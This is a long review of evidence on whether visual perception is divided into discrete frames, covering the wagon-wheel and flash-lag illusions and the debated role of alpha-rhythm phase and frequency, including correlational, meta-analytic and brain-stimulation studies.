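In films, wagon wheels often seem to turn backwards because of *aliasing*, an error that arises when a camera samples a repeating pattern too rarely. A wheel with identical spokes looks the same each time it turns by the distance from one spoke to the next, here called one cycle. If the wheel advances three quarters of a cycle between frames, each spoke is then a quarter of a cycle short of where the spoke ahead of it was. Because the spokes are identical, the new frame looks exactly as it would if the wheel had turned back a quarter of a cycle. Viewers match each spoke to the nearest one in the previous frame, so they see the wheel turn backwards.

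A repeating pattern on film appears to move forward if it advances less than half a cycle between frames, backward if it advances between half a cycle and a whole one, and not at all if it advances a whole cycle. *Reversed Phi and the “Phenomenal Phenomena” Revisited* points out that the reversal on film is already present in the images that reach the eye, so it reveals little about vision.

But people also see a wheel reverse in sunlight, where nothing outside the observer divides the motion into frames. Purves and colleagues analysed this effect in 1996 and suggested that the visual system itself divides its input into episodes. *The wagon-wheel illusion in continuous light* (Andrews and Purves, 2005) lists how the effect differs from the film version. The wheel never seems to stand still, the reversal can take seconds or even minutes to appear, and it occurs only when between about 2 and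 20 spokes pass a point each second.

VanRullen, Reddy and Koch measured the illusion at different speeds and spoke widths in *Attention-driven discrete sampling of motion perception* (2005). Reversals were most common when the pattern repeated about 10 times a second at any given point, however finely the pattern was divided. If the pattern advances three quarters of a cycle between frames at this rate, the visual system must take about 13 frames a second (10 ÷ 0.75). The peak disappeared when people were distracted by another task, so they proposed that attention produces the frames.

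The group then looked for brain activity linked to the illusion. In *The continuous wagon wheel illusion is associated with changes in electroencephalogram power*, people reported which way a steadily turning wheel seemed to move while the researchers recorded EEG from 32 channels. The stimulus was physically the same throughout, but activity at around 13 Hz differed in strength between periods of true and reversed motion. This frequency closely matches the estimated frame rate, but the finding is only a correlation, and a rhythm could change in strength when perception switches without cutting the motion into frames. Since 13 Hz lies at the top of the alpha range, the result also added to interest in the alpha rhythm as a possible clock for perception.

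### Competing motion detectors

Kline, Holcombe and Eagleman (2004) confirmed that most people see the illusion but explained it without frames. Their account uses a standard model of how neurons detect motion, the Reichardt detector, which compares the signal from one place with a delayed signal from a neighbouring place.

Such a detector can produce an error much like the camera's. Suppose the two places are a quarter of a cycle apart and spokes move to the right at 10 cycles a second. A spoke passes the left-hand place and reaches the right-hand place 25 ms later. After another 75 ms, the *next* spoke passes the left-hand place. A detector for leftward motion with a 75 ms delay will respond as if one spoke had moved from right to left. The detector samples space at separate points, but it works continuously in time.

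Normally the correct detectors respond more strongly and determine what people see. On this account, they adapt and weaken after long viewing, and the mistaken ones briefly take over. Two of the group's findings fit this well. The lengths of the reversals followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve typical when two percepts compete. And when people watched two identical wheels, the wheels usually reversed at different times, which would be odd if a single sampling process covered the whole scene.

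Andrews and Purves accept both findings but reject the conclusion. Competition needs a second motion signal, which snapshots could supply. The visual system might also use separate frames for each object. They add that Reichardt detectors respond to particular speeds, whereas the illusion depends on the number of cycles per second. *Reichardt Detectors and Illusory Motion Reversal* (2006), a blog post, summarises the other side's reply that only the detector's subunits respond to particular speeds. Full detectors respond to cycles per second, so they can explain the peak at 10 Hz.

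Patterns defined by something other than brightness provide a better argument for snapshots. VanRullen and colleagues found the same 10 Hz peak with these patterns, although simple detectors respond to them poorly. *The Continuous Wagon Wheel Illusion and the ‘When’ Pathway* places snapshots at a higher level of the visual system and detector errors at a lower one, and allows that both may contribute.

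Several other results are hard to reconcile with perceptual frames. White (2018) notes in a review, *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, that even at the peak, people reported reversals on no more than 30 per cent of trials, and that Kline and colleagues found the illusion needs at least 14 seconds of viewing. If the visual system always took frames, it is hard to see why the illusion would be so rare and so slow to start. Arnold and colleagues found a peak at 10 Hz for patterns that differed in brightness, but at 5 Hz for red and green patterns of equal brightness. They suggest that attention cannot follow changes faster than about 10 a second, and so loses track of which spoke is which.

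The independent reversals make it very unlikely that all of vision shares one frame rate. Attention could still sample the scene object by object, and VanRullen, the main defender of perceptual frames, has moved towards this view. VanRullen (2016) suggests that vision may combine a sensory rhythm of about 10 Hz with an attentional one of about 7 Hz. This proposal fits more of the data, but allowing several frame rates also makes it harder to refute.

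### One frame length for two illusions

Frames could also explain why people misjudge the position of moving objects. In the *flash-lag* illusion, a light flashes exactly beside a moving bar, but the bar seems ahead of the light. In the *Fröhlich* illusion, a moving bar suddenly appears, and people see it start further along its path than it did.

Schneider (2018), in *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences*, explains both illusions with one assumption, that the visual system registers a moving object only at its last position in each frame. A flash does not move, so it is registered where it occurred, but the moving bar is registered where it is when the frame ends. The flash can occur at any point in the frame, so the bar's lead should vary evenly between zero and one frame's worth of movement, averaging half a frame's worth. The same holds for a bar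 that appears partway through a frame.

Typical Fröhlich effects correspond to about 50 ms of movement, which implies frames of 100 ms. Flash-lag effects of 60 to 77.5 ms imply frames of 120 to 155 ms. The model also correctly predicts no illusion when the bar stops at the moment of the flash. Schneider fitted the model to detailed flash-lag data from three people and obtained frames of about 150, 150 and 200 ms.

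Morrow and Samaha reasoned that if frame length differs between people and causes both illusions, people with long frames should show large effects in both. They found almost no correlation between the two effects (−0.008). *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* notes that their sample was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.39. But a later study of 106 people, with reliable measurements, also found a correlation close to zero (0.1, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.34).

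These results rule out the strong correlation that a shared frame length should produce if it were the main reason people differ in these illusions. Frames could still be nearly the same length in everyone, with people differing in the illusions for other reasons. Each task could also have its own frame, though Schneider's explanation would then be much less simple. Flash-lag also has other explanations, including postdiction, in which the bar's movement after the flash changes where people see the bar.

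### Processing, content and gaps

Someone who says that perception works in frames could mean any of three things:

- **Frames in processing:** some stage of the brain handles its input in batches.
- **Frames in content:** what a person experiences changes in steps, and everything within a step seems simultaneous.
- **Gaps in consciousness:** between frames, the person experiences nothing at all.

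Processing could have frames when content does not. Schneider proposes that the brain samples the input and then reconstructs smooth motion, much as a computer fills in the pictures of a compressed video. The reverse is also possible. Elliott and Giersch describe experiments in which two shapes appeared on opposite sides of a screen, 17 ms apart. People called them simultaneous as often as when there was no delay, but their key presses were biased towards the side of the second shape. Some part of the brain had registered the order even though people could not report it.

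White's main objection to frames in content is that experience ought to be jerky, like a faster version of what L.M. saw when she poured tea. Defenders reply that the brain may smear information across frames or fill in the motion, as it fills in the blind spot of each eye. But then the content would no longer be a series of stills, and the frame theory would be a claim only about processing. Content does seem to come in steps in a rare case, an illusion that Nakayama, Motoyoshi and Sato (2018) describe in *Discretized Theta-Rhythm Perception Revealed by Moving Stimuli*. When a window moves smoothly across a striped pattern that stays still or drifts the other way, people see a series of flickering snapshots, at 3 to 8 a second. The rate hardly changes with the details of the display, which suggests that it comes from the observer. However, the effect is vivid because ordinary motion does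 not look like this.

Percepts could also *occur* at separate moments and still present smooth motion. In *Building perception block by block*, Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) defend a view of this kind, in which unconscious processing runs continuously but conscious percepts arise only at certain times.

Perceptual frames need not have gaps between them. In Schneider's model, each frame begins as the last one ends, but Madl and colleagues endorse a theory in which conscious events are "discrete, coherent episodes separated by quite short periods of no conscious content". It is hard to think of a behavioural test for such gaps. If people miss a flash, their visual system may have been less sensitive at that instant while they remained conscious of everything else. If they report it, the brain may have stored the signal until the next episode began. Nobody could notice a gap directly,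 because they would have no experience during it. Someone who was unconscious for a few milliseconds in every hundred could therefore give the same answers in all these experiments as someone who was continuously conscious.

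## Brain recordings that link the alpha rhythm to perception

If perception works in frames, something in the brain has to time them. The usual candidate is the alpha rhythm, because its cycle of about 100 ms matches Stroud's estimate of a frame's length. Some researchers claim that people detect a brief stimulus better at some points in the alpha cycle than at others. A separate claim, easily confused with the first, is that people with faster alpha rhythms can tell two stimuli apart at shorter gaps.

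### One cycle as one sample

In the simplest version of the idea, the visual system takes one sample per alpha cycle. Schoffelen, Pesci and Noppeney (2024), in *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception*, call this the *alpha temporal resolution hypothesis*. On this view, the visual system combines signals that arrive in the same cycle and separates those that arrive in different cycles, so two flashes in the same cycle look like one. Faster rhythms have shorter cycles (83 ms at 12 Hz against 125 ms at 8 Hz), so they should give finer resolution.

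The formula for perceptual frames predicts that two flashes 40 ms apart have a 68 per cent chance (1 − 40/125) of sharing a cycle at 8 Hz, but only a 52 per cent chance at 12 Hz. The fusion threshold, where the chance is 50 per cent, should be half a cycle, or about 63 ms at 8 Hz and 42 ms at 12 Hz. Some measurements fit this well. *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception* (Samaha and Romei, 2024) puts the two-flash threshold in adults at about 40 to 60 ms. But the 25 ms that Herzog and colleagues give for vision would need a cycle of 50 ms, or a rhythm of 20 Hz, which is far too fast for alpha.

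Most people's rhythms also differ by much less than 4 Hz. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* reported an average of 10.3 Hz and a standard deviation of 0.8 Hz in 61 people. The hypothesis predicts a threshold of about 53 ms for a person one standard deviation below that average and 45 ms for a person one standard deviation above it. Many other things could change a person's threshold by 8 ms, so small experiments could easily miss the effect.

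The rhythm could also affect perception without creating frames. VanRullen distinguishes discrete perception from *rhythmic* perception, in which the visual areas become more and less responsive during each cycle but never divide their input into batches. Two flashes half a cycle apart would then arrive when the visual system was in opposite states, and a person might miss one and report a single flash. Samaha and Romei cite two findings that favour rhythmic perception: alpha affects the size of the brain's early responses to a stimulus more than their timing, and people with faster rhythms do not have earlier responses.

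### Alpha phase and detection

The *phase* of a rhythm is the point it has reached in its cycle. To test whether phase affects perception, experimenters show a stimulus so faint or brief that people notice it only some of the time. They then compare the phase just before the stimuli people noticed with the phase just before those they missed. Two separate studies in 2009, one by Busch, Dubois and VanRullen and the other by Mathewson and colleagues, reported that phase predicted whether people noticed the stimulus. Ruzzoli and colleagues failed to replicate the effect in 2019, and other studies have also reported negative results.

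The sampling hypothesis also predicts a more specific effect, that of phase, because whether two flashes share a cycle depends on where in the cycle the first one falls. In work summarised in Samaha and Romei's *Alpha-band Brain Dynamics and Temporal Processing*, Ronconi and colleagues found that the phase of alpha in visual areas predicted whether people saw two flashes 40 ms apart as one. When the flashes appeared in different places 120 ms apart, the phase of a slower rhythm in the parietal cortex predicted whether people saw motion between them. The size of the flash-lag illusion also varies with phase, most strongly at about 7 Hz.

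These results fit several rhythms with different roles better than a single clock. Because researchers can examine many combinations of frequency, brain area and moment, a phase effect in one combination is weak evidence unless they chose that combination in advance.

Phase also differs from *power*, the strength of the rhythm. According to *The alpha rhythm*, a review, people detect fewer faint stimuli when alpha is strong. Some studies trace this to a change in the response criterion.

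### Alpha frequency and temporal resolution

Evidence that the speed of the alpha rhythm matters goes back to 1967, when Kristofferson asked people to distinguish a light and a sound that ended together from a pair that ended at different times. People with faster rhythms could do this when the two endings were closer together. The correlation was 0.64 in a group of 8 and 0.74 in a group of 13.

Samaha and Postle (2015) tested the idea with two-flash fusion. In half of the trials, a single flash lasted as long as a whole two-flash sequence, so people could not use total duration as a clue. People with faster alpha rhythms had lower thresholds, with a correlation of about −0.5. The same person also did better on trials when their alpha was slightly faster just before the flashes.

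*Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception* (Cecere, Rees and Romei, 2015) used an illusion in which one flash looks like two if two beeps accompany it within about 100 ms. Among 22 people, those with slower alpha rhythms saw the illusion at longer gaps between the beeps (a correlation of 0.70).

Other groups have replicated parts of this. Gray and Emmanouil used Samaha and Postle's stimuli with 31 people and again found that faster rhythms went with lower thresholds. When they put a flickering ring around the flashes, the correlation was no longer significant. Drewes, Muschter and colleagues, in *Individual resting-state alpha peak frequency and within-trial changes in alpha peak frequency*, found the link both between people and within trials.

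In the most direct replication of Samaha and Postle's experiment, Haarlem, Mitchell and colleagues (2024, *Individual peak alpha frequency correlates with visual temporal resolution*) reproduced only some of the original findings. They also tested critical flicker frequency and found that it did not correlate with alpha frequency. An earlier version of the paper, *Alpha-band oscillations and visual temporal resolution*, concludes that the relationship may be very small and may appear only with particular stimuli. If alpha set a general limit on the temporal resolution of vision, it should affect flicker perception as well. Three earlier studies did find correlations with flicker, of 0.33 to 0.6, but they combined healthy people with patients whose liver disease slows the rhythm and may impair vision in other ways.

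### A null result and two meta-analyses

The main challenge came from Buergers and Noppeney (2022). Over several days, they showed 20 people two flashes with no sound, one sound or two sounds, and measured thresholds in three ways. In almost every analysis, alpha frequency did not predict differences between people or between trials.

Samaha and Romei reply that most of the correlations between people were in the predicted direction. They also point out that the flashes appeared 15 degrees to the left, roughly where the left eye has its blind spot, so some people may have seen them with only one eye. In addition, if the true correlation were 0.46, an experiment with 20 people would produce a significant result only about half the time. But the experiment had so many trials that it could detect an effect from trial to trial much better, and Samaha and Romei acknowledge that sample size does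 not explain why it found none.

Samaha and Romei's figure of 0.46 comes from a meta-analysis of 27 experiments. They averaged the results within each experiment, and all 27 of the resulting correlations were in the predicted direction, ranging from 0.09 to 0.85. The 95 per cent interval for the pooled value was 0.39 to 0.53. A correlation of 0.46 would mean alpha frequency accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people (0.46² ≈ 0.21). When they instead pooled all 75 separate correlations, 27 of which came from Buergers and Noppeney, the value fell to 0.31.

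Journals may be more likely to publish positive results, which would inflate these values. Samaha and Romei looked for signs of this bias in a funnel plot, a graph of each result against its precision. The plot was mostly symmetrical, with a few unexpectedly large effects. They also calculated that 252 unpublished experiments averaging no effect would be needed to make the pooled result negligible.

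Neither check is very reassuring. The large effects came from the more precise studies, which Samaha and Romei take as evidence against bias. But the usual standard error of a correlation shrinks as the correlation grows, so effects can look precise just because they are large. The figure of 252 accounts only for unpublished experiments, not for published ones whose researchers chose the most favourable of several analyses.

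Schoffelen and colleagues grouped the experiments more selectively, separating those that clearly measured integration windows from the rest. They found correlations between 0.26 and 0.49, depending on the group, and fewer of these were significant after a correction for publication bias. Their main complaint is that the experiments vary greatly in their analyses and often allow several interpretations. *The Influence of Alpha Frequency on Temporal Binding across the Senses* (2024), their reply to critics, lists defining what the hypothesis covers as the first task for future research.

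A positive correlation of some size probably exists, since so many groups have found one. It is probably smaller than 0.46.

### Missed flashes and response criteria

Even a reliable correlation with two-flash thresholds would be hard to interpret. A person may report one flash because the visual system combined the two within an integration window, or because the person missed one, which doesn't involve such a window.

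*Alpha oscillations and aperiodic neural dynamics jointly predict visual temporal resolution* (2026) describes an experiment designed to avoid this problem. Two striped patches, tilted in opposite directions, alternated in the same place for about a second. People saw a single plaid when the patches alternated quickly and two separate patches when they alternated slowly. Missing one brief patch could not produce a plaid, because both patches kept coming back. Among 83 people, those with faster alpha rhythms at rest could separate the patches at faster rates. This is some of the best evidence that the link involves integration.

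The design has weaknesses, several of which the paper's reviewers raised. Some of the patches alternated at rates within the alpha range, so the result may depend on how closely a person's alpha rhythm matched the display's rate. The researchers recorded EEG only at rest, so they could not measure alpha while people watched the display. The experiment also had no trials with a definite correct answer, which makes it hard to separate sensitivity from criterion.

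That last gap matters because people's answers depended on what they had just seen. The average threshold was about 86 ms after they reported a plaid and 69 ms after they reported separate patches. This 17 ms shift is slightly larger than the standard deviation between people, and a resting rhythm measured beforehand cannot explain it. Either the integration window changes from one trial to the next or people change how they classify what they see. People with faster rhythms were less affected by their previous answer and more confident. Clearer percepts could explain both findings, but so might greater skill at the task.

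Criterion shifts cannot explain every positive result. In 1977, Coffin and Ganz showed people two flashes separated either by gaps they could sometimes detect or by 12 ms, which almost always looked like a single flash. When alpha was faster, people reported two flashes more often at the longer gaps but not at 12 ms. Noguchi also found a link with sensitivity, but not with criterion, in the illusion with beeps.

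### Measuring the speed of the rhythm

Researchers can measure a person's alpha frequency in several ways. They can record with eyes open or closed, use different electrodes, and take either the strongest frequency or a weighted average across the alpha range.

Researchers also have to account for *aperiodic* activity, the part of the EEG that has no rhythm. Its power falls steadily as frequency rises, so the alpha peak sits on a slope, which makes the peak appear at a slightly lower frequency than its true one. The slope is steeper in some people than in others, and this difference could be mistaken for a difference in alpha frequency. Researchers can estimate the slope and remove it. In the experiment with striped patches, people with steeper slopes switched more sharply from one answer to the other as the rate changed, independently of their alpha frequency. The experimenters interpreted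 this as more precise perception, but it could also mean that those people made more consistent decisions.

The method used to measure a person's alpha frequency seems to matter little when they are at rest with eyes closed. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* compared the strongest frequency, the weighted average and the peak after removing the slope, and the three measures correlated at 0.92 or above. With eyes open, however, 17 of the 61 people had no reliably measurable peak.

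Single-trial measurements of alpha frequency are less reliable because each uses less than a second of noisy signal. Samaha and Romei warn that, with the common method for tracking frequency from moment to moment, a change in power or spectral slope can look like a change in frequency. This weakens the evidence from trial-to-trial differences, which would otherwise be stronger than comparisons between people because the fast and slow trials come from the same person.

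### Effects without a gap to resolve

If alpha matters because two stimuli can share a cycle, its speed should make no difference when there is only one stimulus, or when two are more than a cycle apart. Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, tested both cases. They analysed data from 68 healthy people and 113 people with schizophrenia, who tend to have slower alpha rhythms. Each person saw two short vertical lines, one above the other, and said whether the lower one was shifted left or right. Sometimes the lines appeared alone, and sometimes a mask followed 30 or 150 ms after they appeared.

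People with faster rhythms did better in all three conditions. The mask also reduced their accuracy less, and this advantage was no larger at 30 ms than at 150 ms. The slowest rhythm the researchers accepted was 7.25 Hz, which has a cycle of 138 ms, so at 150 ms the lines and the mask could not have started within the same cycle for any participant. Menétrey and colleagues suggest that a faster rhythm reflects faster processing in general, perhaps because of better connections between brain areas. The sampling hypothesis might still fit the masking results if a mask can disrupt the processing of the lines without merging with them, but that would not explain why people with faster rhythms also did better without a mask.

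Romei and Tarasi (2026), in *Alpha frequency shapes perceptual sensitivity by modulating optimal phase likelihood*, also found an effect with only one stimulus, but interpret it as evidence of sampling. They tested 125 people and analysed data from 116. A checkerboard appeared for 59 ms, and people said whether it contained faint grey circles, which it did on half the trials. They adjusted the contrast for each person so that about 70 per cent of answers would be correct. They then compared the third of trials preceded by the fastest alpha with the third preceded by the slowest. Accuracy was 76 per cent on the fast trials and 72 per cent on the slow ones. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.65 on the fast trials and 1.46 on the slow ones, and the criterion hardly differed.

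Romei and Tarasi suggest that the visual system works best during one part of the alpha cycle, and that a faster rhythm is more likely to pass through that part while the stimulus is on the screen. In 59 ms, a rhythm of 12 Hz completes 71 per cent of a cycle and a rhythm of 8 Hz only 47 per cent. If so, phase should matter more when alpha is slow. Accuracy depended on phase in the third of people with the slowest rhythms, but there was no detectable effect in the third with the fastest. Romei and Tarasi think this could explain why studies of phase disagree. However, when they tested across all trials whether the effect of phase depended on frequency, the evidence was weak (a Bayes factor of 1.24, where 1 favours neither answer).

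The proposed mechanism also assumes that several short periods in the best part of the cycle are better than one long one, which Romei and Tarasi propose but did not test. Without this assumption, a faster rhythm would not help, because a 59 ms stimulus spends the same total time in the best part of the cycle at any speed, averaged over many trials. Alpha was also only slightly faster before correct answers (11.35 Hz on average) than before errors (11.30 Hz), a difference of about 0.4 ms per cycle. Noise in the measurements may hide a larger difference, but a difference of 0.4 ms would hardly change which part of the cycle coincided with the stimulus.

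The sampling hypothesis has also failed where it should apply. If alpha cycles are the frames in Schneider's model, people with slower rhythms should see larger flash-lag and Fröhlich illusions. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* reports no significant correlation between alpha frequency and any of eight illusions of motion and position, whichever of three measures the researchers used. For flash-lag, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation with peak frequency ran from −0.02 to 0.51, so any relationship probably runs opposite to the prediction. For Fröhlich, the interval was −0.31 to 0.21, so a weak effect remains possible.

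Outside vision, the link between the alpha rhythm and perception is unclear. *Beyond the Peak* reports that people's ability to tell two touches apart did not correlate with the peak frequencies of rhythms in the brain area for touch. *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration of bodily signals* reports a role for alpha in a different brain area.

These results fit a general link between fast alpha and good visual performance better than they fit the idea that vision takes one sample per alpha cycle. Samaha and Romei note that the correlation with temporal resolution could be a by-product of better cognitive performance or greater engagement with the task. The experiment with striped patches shows that the link includes integration, but it does not show that the link originates there.

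### From a correlation to experience

A correlation across people cannot show that alpha causes anything. Age slows the rhythm, and alertness might affect both alpha and performance. Experimenters can address this problem by trying to change the rhythm directly.

Even if a faster rhythm improves temporal resolution, it might do so only at an early stage of vision, without updating experience more often. Phase effects are ambiguous in the same way as masking, because a person who reports no flash may have experienced it and immediately forgotten it.

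Hearing also limits how widely the hypothesis could apply. People can hear two clicks as separate when they are only 2 or 3 ms apart. If all experience came in frames of one alpha cycle, and everything within a frame seemed simultaneous, they could almost never do this. Alpha could therefore at most set frames for vision, or for some visual content.

The correlations closest to the content of experience come from illusions in which people report the speed of a rhythm that is not in the display. A stationary wheel with many fine spokes seems to flicker when people see it out of the corner of the eye. Sokoliuk and VanRullen found that the rate of this flicker correlated at about 0.8 with a person's alpha frequency. Minami and Amano found a correlation of similar size for the rate at which a moving border seems to jitter. Alpha may always be present in visual experience, and these displays may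 just make it noticeable. Or the displays may disturb the visual system in a way that adds a flicker ordinary vision does not have.

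## Experiments that change the speed of the alpha rhythm

Age or alertness could explain the link between fast alpha rhythms and good temporal resolution. *The Role of Oscillatory Phase in Determining the Temporal Organization of Perception* (Ronconi and Melcher, 2017) adds that the rhythm might be a by-product with no role in perception. To rule out these explanations, experimenters try to change the speed of a person's alpha rhythm and test that person's perception at each speed.

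### The predicted change

Most of these experiments try to shift the alpha rhythm to 2 Hz above or below the person's individual alpha frequency (IAF). The table shows what should happen to someone with an IAF of 10 Hz, assuming that vision takes one sample per cycle and that the rhythm shifts by the full 2 Hz.

| Rhythm | Integration window (one cycle) | Fusion threshold (half a cycle) | Chance of seeing flashes 40 ms apart as two |
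|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Hz | 125 ms | 63 ms | 32% |
| 10 Hz | 100 ms | 50 ms | 40% |
| 12 Hz | 83 ms | 42 ms | 48% |

The window should grow by 25 ms when the rhythm slows and shrink by 17 ms when it speeds up. If the rhythm shifts only partway, the changes will be smaller. For example, a 0.5 Hz shift would change the cycle by only about 5 ms.

### Two ways to push a rhythm

In transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS), electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current that reverses direction at a chosen frequency. The current makes neurons slightly more likely to fire at one point in each cycle and slightly less likely at another. If enough neurons synchronize with the current, the brain's rhythm takes on the current's frequency, an effect called *entrainment*. A weak current can entrain the rhythm only if its frequency is close to the rhythm's natural frequency, so an attempt to shift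 the rhythm further has a larger predicted effect but is less likely to work.

The other method is to show flashes or play sounds at the chosen rate. Each flash or sound tends to reset the phase of the ongoing rhythm, so a regular series can synchronize the rhythm with the stimuli. According to *Electrophysiological and Behavioral Effects of Alpha-Band Sensory Entrainment*, a review, most experiments use series lasting 0.5 to 5 seconds, and the alpha rhythm stays stronger for two or three cycles afterwards. That gives experimenters about 200 to 300 ms to test perception.

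### The sound-induced flash illusion

The best-known of these experiments used the illusion in which two beeps make one flash look like two. The first beep coincides with the flash, and the second follows after a variable gap. Cecere and colleagues cite evidence that the illusion is more than a counting mistake, since it is accompanied by stronger activity in early visual areas and speeds up responses much as a real second flash does.

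In the proposed explanation, each beep resets the alpha rhythm in the visual cortex and briefly makes the cortex more excitable. If the second beep arrives while the brain is still processing the flash, it boosts the fading signal, and the brain treats the boost as a new flash. Processing takes about one alpha cycle, so a slower rhythm should give the second beep more time to have this effect. The window in this task is therefore the time during which a sound can alter how a flash is perceived, which differs from the fusion threshold for two real flashes.

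Twelve people did the task while receiving transcranial alternating current stimulation over the visual cortex at their individual alpha frequency, 2 Hz above it and 2 Hz below it. The gap between the beeps varied from 36 to 204 ms, and the researchers defined the window as the gap at which reports of the illusion fell most steeply. The window averaged 97.9 ms with stimulation at the individual alpha frequency, 92.7 ms with the faster current and 106.4 ms with the slower one.

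Both changes were in the predicted direction but only about a third of the predicted size. If the window lasts one cycle, they correspond to a shift in the rhythm of 0.6 to 0.8 Hz rather than 2 Hz. The difference between the fast and slow conditions was clear, averaging 1.2 times its standard deviation across people. The narrowing with the faster current was much less certain, because it was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p value of about 0.10.

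Cecere and colleagues also report that in all three conditions, people's windows correlated with the cycle length of the current they received. They take this as evidence that the current worked in individuals. But they had set each person's current at a fixed distance from that person's IAF, and their first experiment had already found that IAF correlates with the window. The same correlations would therefore have appeared even if the current had no effect.

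The stimulation changed reports of the illusion only at gaps near 100 ms. The researchers interpret this as evidence that people had not become more willing to report the illusion in general. However, a change in response criterion would also have the most effect at the gaps where people are unsure what they saw.

### tACS and two-flash fusion

Battaglini, Mena and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Alpha tACS on the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*, stimulated the right side of the brain with a 10 Hz current, an 18 Hz current and a sham current that lasted only seconds, each on a separate day. They analysed data from 26 people. For flashes on the left, which the right hemisphere processes, people reported two flashes 62 per cent of the time with the 10 Hz current and 68 per cent with the sham. The difference was not significant for flashes on the right. The effect on the left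 appeared only when the analysis took account of each person's alpha frequency, and the gap between flashes at which people reported two flashes 75 per cent of the time did not change significantly.

The sampling hypothesis does not easily explain this result. The average natural rhythm was 10.2 Hz, so a 10 Hz current should have lengthened the average cycle by only 2 ms. In addition, every trial contained two flashes, so the drop could reflect greater caution about answering "two".

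In *Testing the effect of tACS over parietal cortex*, Ronconi, Melcher and colleagues (2022) stimulated the right parietal cortex at 2 Hz above and below each participant's individual alpha frequency while participants either combined or separated two visual displays. The stimulation did not have the predicted effect on accuracy, but it did not consistently shift the alpha rhythm either, so the null result does not show that changing the rhythm's speed has no effect.

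*Bifocal alpha-band tACS modulates temporal sampling in visual perception* (Santoni, Di Dona and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 people with stimulation on both sides of the head. Each person did the two-flash task in three 15-minute blocks on the same day, with the current at IAF, IAF + 2 Hz and IAF − 2 Hz. The flashes lasted 10 ms each and came 10 to 70 ms apart, on the left or right of the screen. One trial in five had a single flash.

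People recognised two flashes on the right more accurately with the faster current than with the slower one (z = 2.77, p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). There was no difference for flashes on the left (p = 0.84), even though both hemispheres received the current. The current's frequency had no significant effect on single-flash trials. This is some evidence against a criterion shift, because people who became readier to say "two" should have made more mistakes on those trials. Since there was no sham condition, the experiment cannot show whether the faster current improved performance or the slower one impaired it.

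EEG recordings before and after each block showed no shift in alpha frequency. Alpha power fell after all three currents, and the aperiodic slope became flatter after the fastest one. Santoni and colleagues suggest that the faster current may have made the cortex more excitable, which could improve performance without changing the length of a sample. They warn against firm conclusions about a causal role for alpha frequency itself.

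### Rhythmic lights and sounds

Ronconi and Melcher had tried sensory entrainment but found little evidence that the speed of the rhythm mattered. They had used the same frequencies for everyone in a group, so differences in natural rhythm might have hidden an effect. In *Alpha-band sensory entrainment alters the duration of temporal windows in visual perception*, Ronconi, Busch and Melcher (2018) therefore set the frequencies individually. Each of 29 people saw and heard 16 flashes with tones, at a rate 2 Hz above or below their individual alpha frequency (IAF). Two 10 ms displays followed, 50 ms apart.

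Each display showed some of the rings in a grid of 16 positions. One task was a version of Di Lollo's, in which people had to combine the two displays to find the only empty position. In the other, they had to find the position where each display had shown half a ring, which required them to keep the two displays apart. This design is better than two-flash fusion because the stimuli are the same in both tasks, every trial has a correct answer, and guessing is right only one time in 16. A general gain in alertness should improve performance on both tasks, whereas a shorter window should make it harder to find the empty position and easier to find the half rings.

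The speed of the series had no significant effect on either task when results were averaged over the 300 ms after it ended. In the first 100 ms, people were slightly better at separating the displays after the faster series (76 per cent, against 74 after the slower series) and worse at combining them (59 per cent against 63). These differences are small. If vision took one sample per cycle and the rhythm had followed the series completely, the chance that the two displays fell in different cycles should have differed by about 24 percentage points between the two speeds.

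Between 100 and 200 ms, the effects ran in the opposite direction. This reversal suggests that accuracy may rise and fall with the phase of the entrained rhythm, without any change in the window. Rhythms of 8 and 12 Hz that start in step are half a cycle apart after 125 ms, so each would give higher accuracy at different moments. If the window had really changed, the difference in accuracy should have persisted when averaged over whole cycles, and it did not.

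The researchers recorded no EEG during the task, so they could not check whether the series had changed the rhythm. They also acknowledge that the first display might have reset it. The flickering ring in Gray and Emmanouil's experiment may have weakened alpha's influence in a similar way.

### A large effect on vision and touch

The strongest positive result comes from *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration* (2026). Robots tapped a visible rubber hand and the person's own hidden hand, either together or up to 400 ms apart. People judged whether the taps were simultaneous and, in separate blocks, whether the rubber hand felt like their own. Thirty people did both tasks on three different days, with tACS over the parietal cortex at 8 Hz, at 13 Hz and with a sham current. The researchers chose 8 and 13 Hz because everyone in an earlier group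 had an alpha rhythm between those frequencies.

| Measure | 8 Hz | Sham | 13 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window for simultaneity | 156 ms | 125 ms | 101 ms |
| Window for feeling that the hand is one's own | 208 ms | 165 ms | 138 ms |
| Sensitivity to simultaneity (d′) | 1.86 | 2.16 | 2.51 |

The stimulation changed sensitivity and had no significant effect on bias, so a criterion shift is an unlikely explanation. The effect is surprisingly large. For someone with a natural rhythm of 10.5 Hz, a complete shift to 8 Hz would lengthen the cycle by 31 per cent, and a shift to 13 Hz would shorten it by 19 per cent. The simultaneity window grew by 25 per cent with 8 Hz stimulation and shrank by 19 per cent with 13 Hz. Either the rhythm followed the current almost completely or something else contributed. The main results include no recording of the rhythm during stimulation that could show which.

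The experiment also tested how people judge whether something they see and something they feel are simultaneous, using repeated taps. Even if the parietal rhythm limits that judgement, the visual system might still separate two flashes in some other way.

### Whether the current moved the rhythm

| tACS experiment | Recording of the rhythm | Shift in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cecere and colleagues | None reported with stimulation | Unknown |
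| Battaglini and colleagues | At rest, before and after | None reported; power did not change |
| Ronconi and colleagues | At rest, before and after | Not consistent |
| Santoni and colleagues | At rest, before and after | None found |

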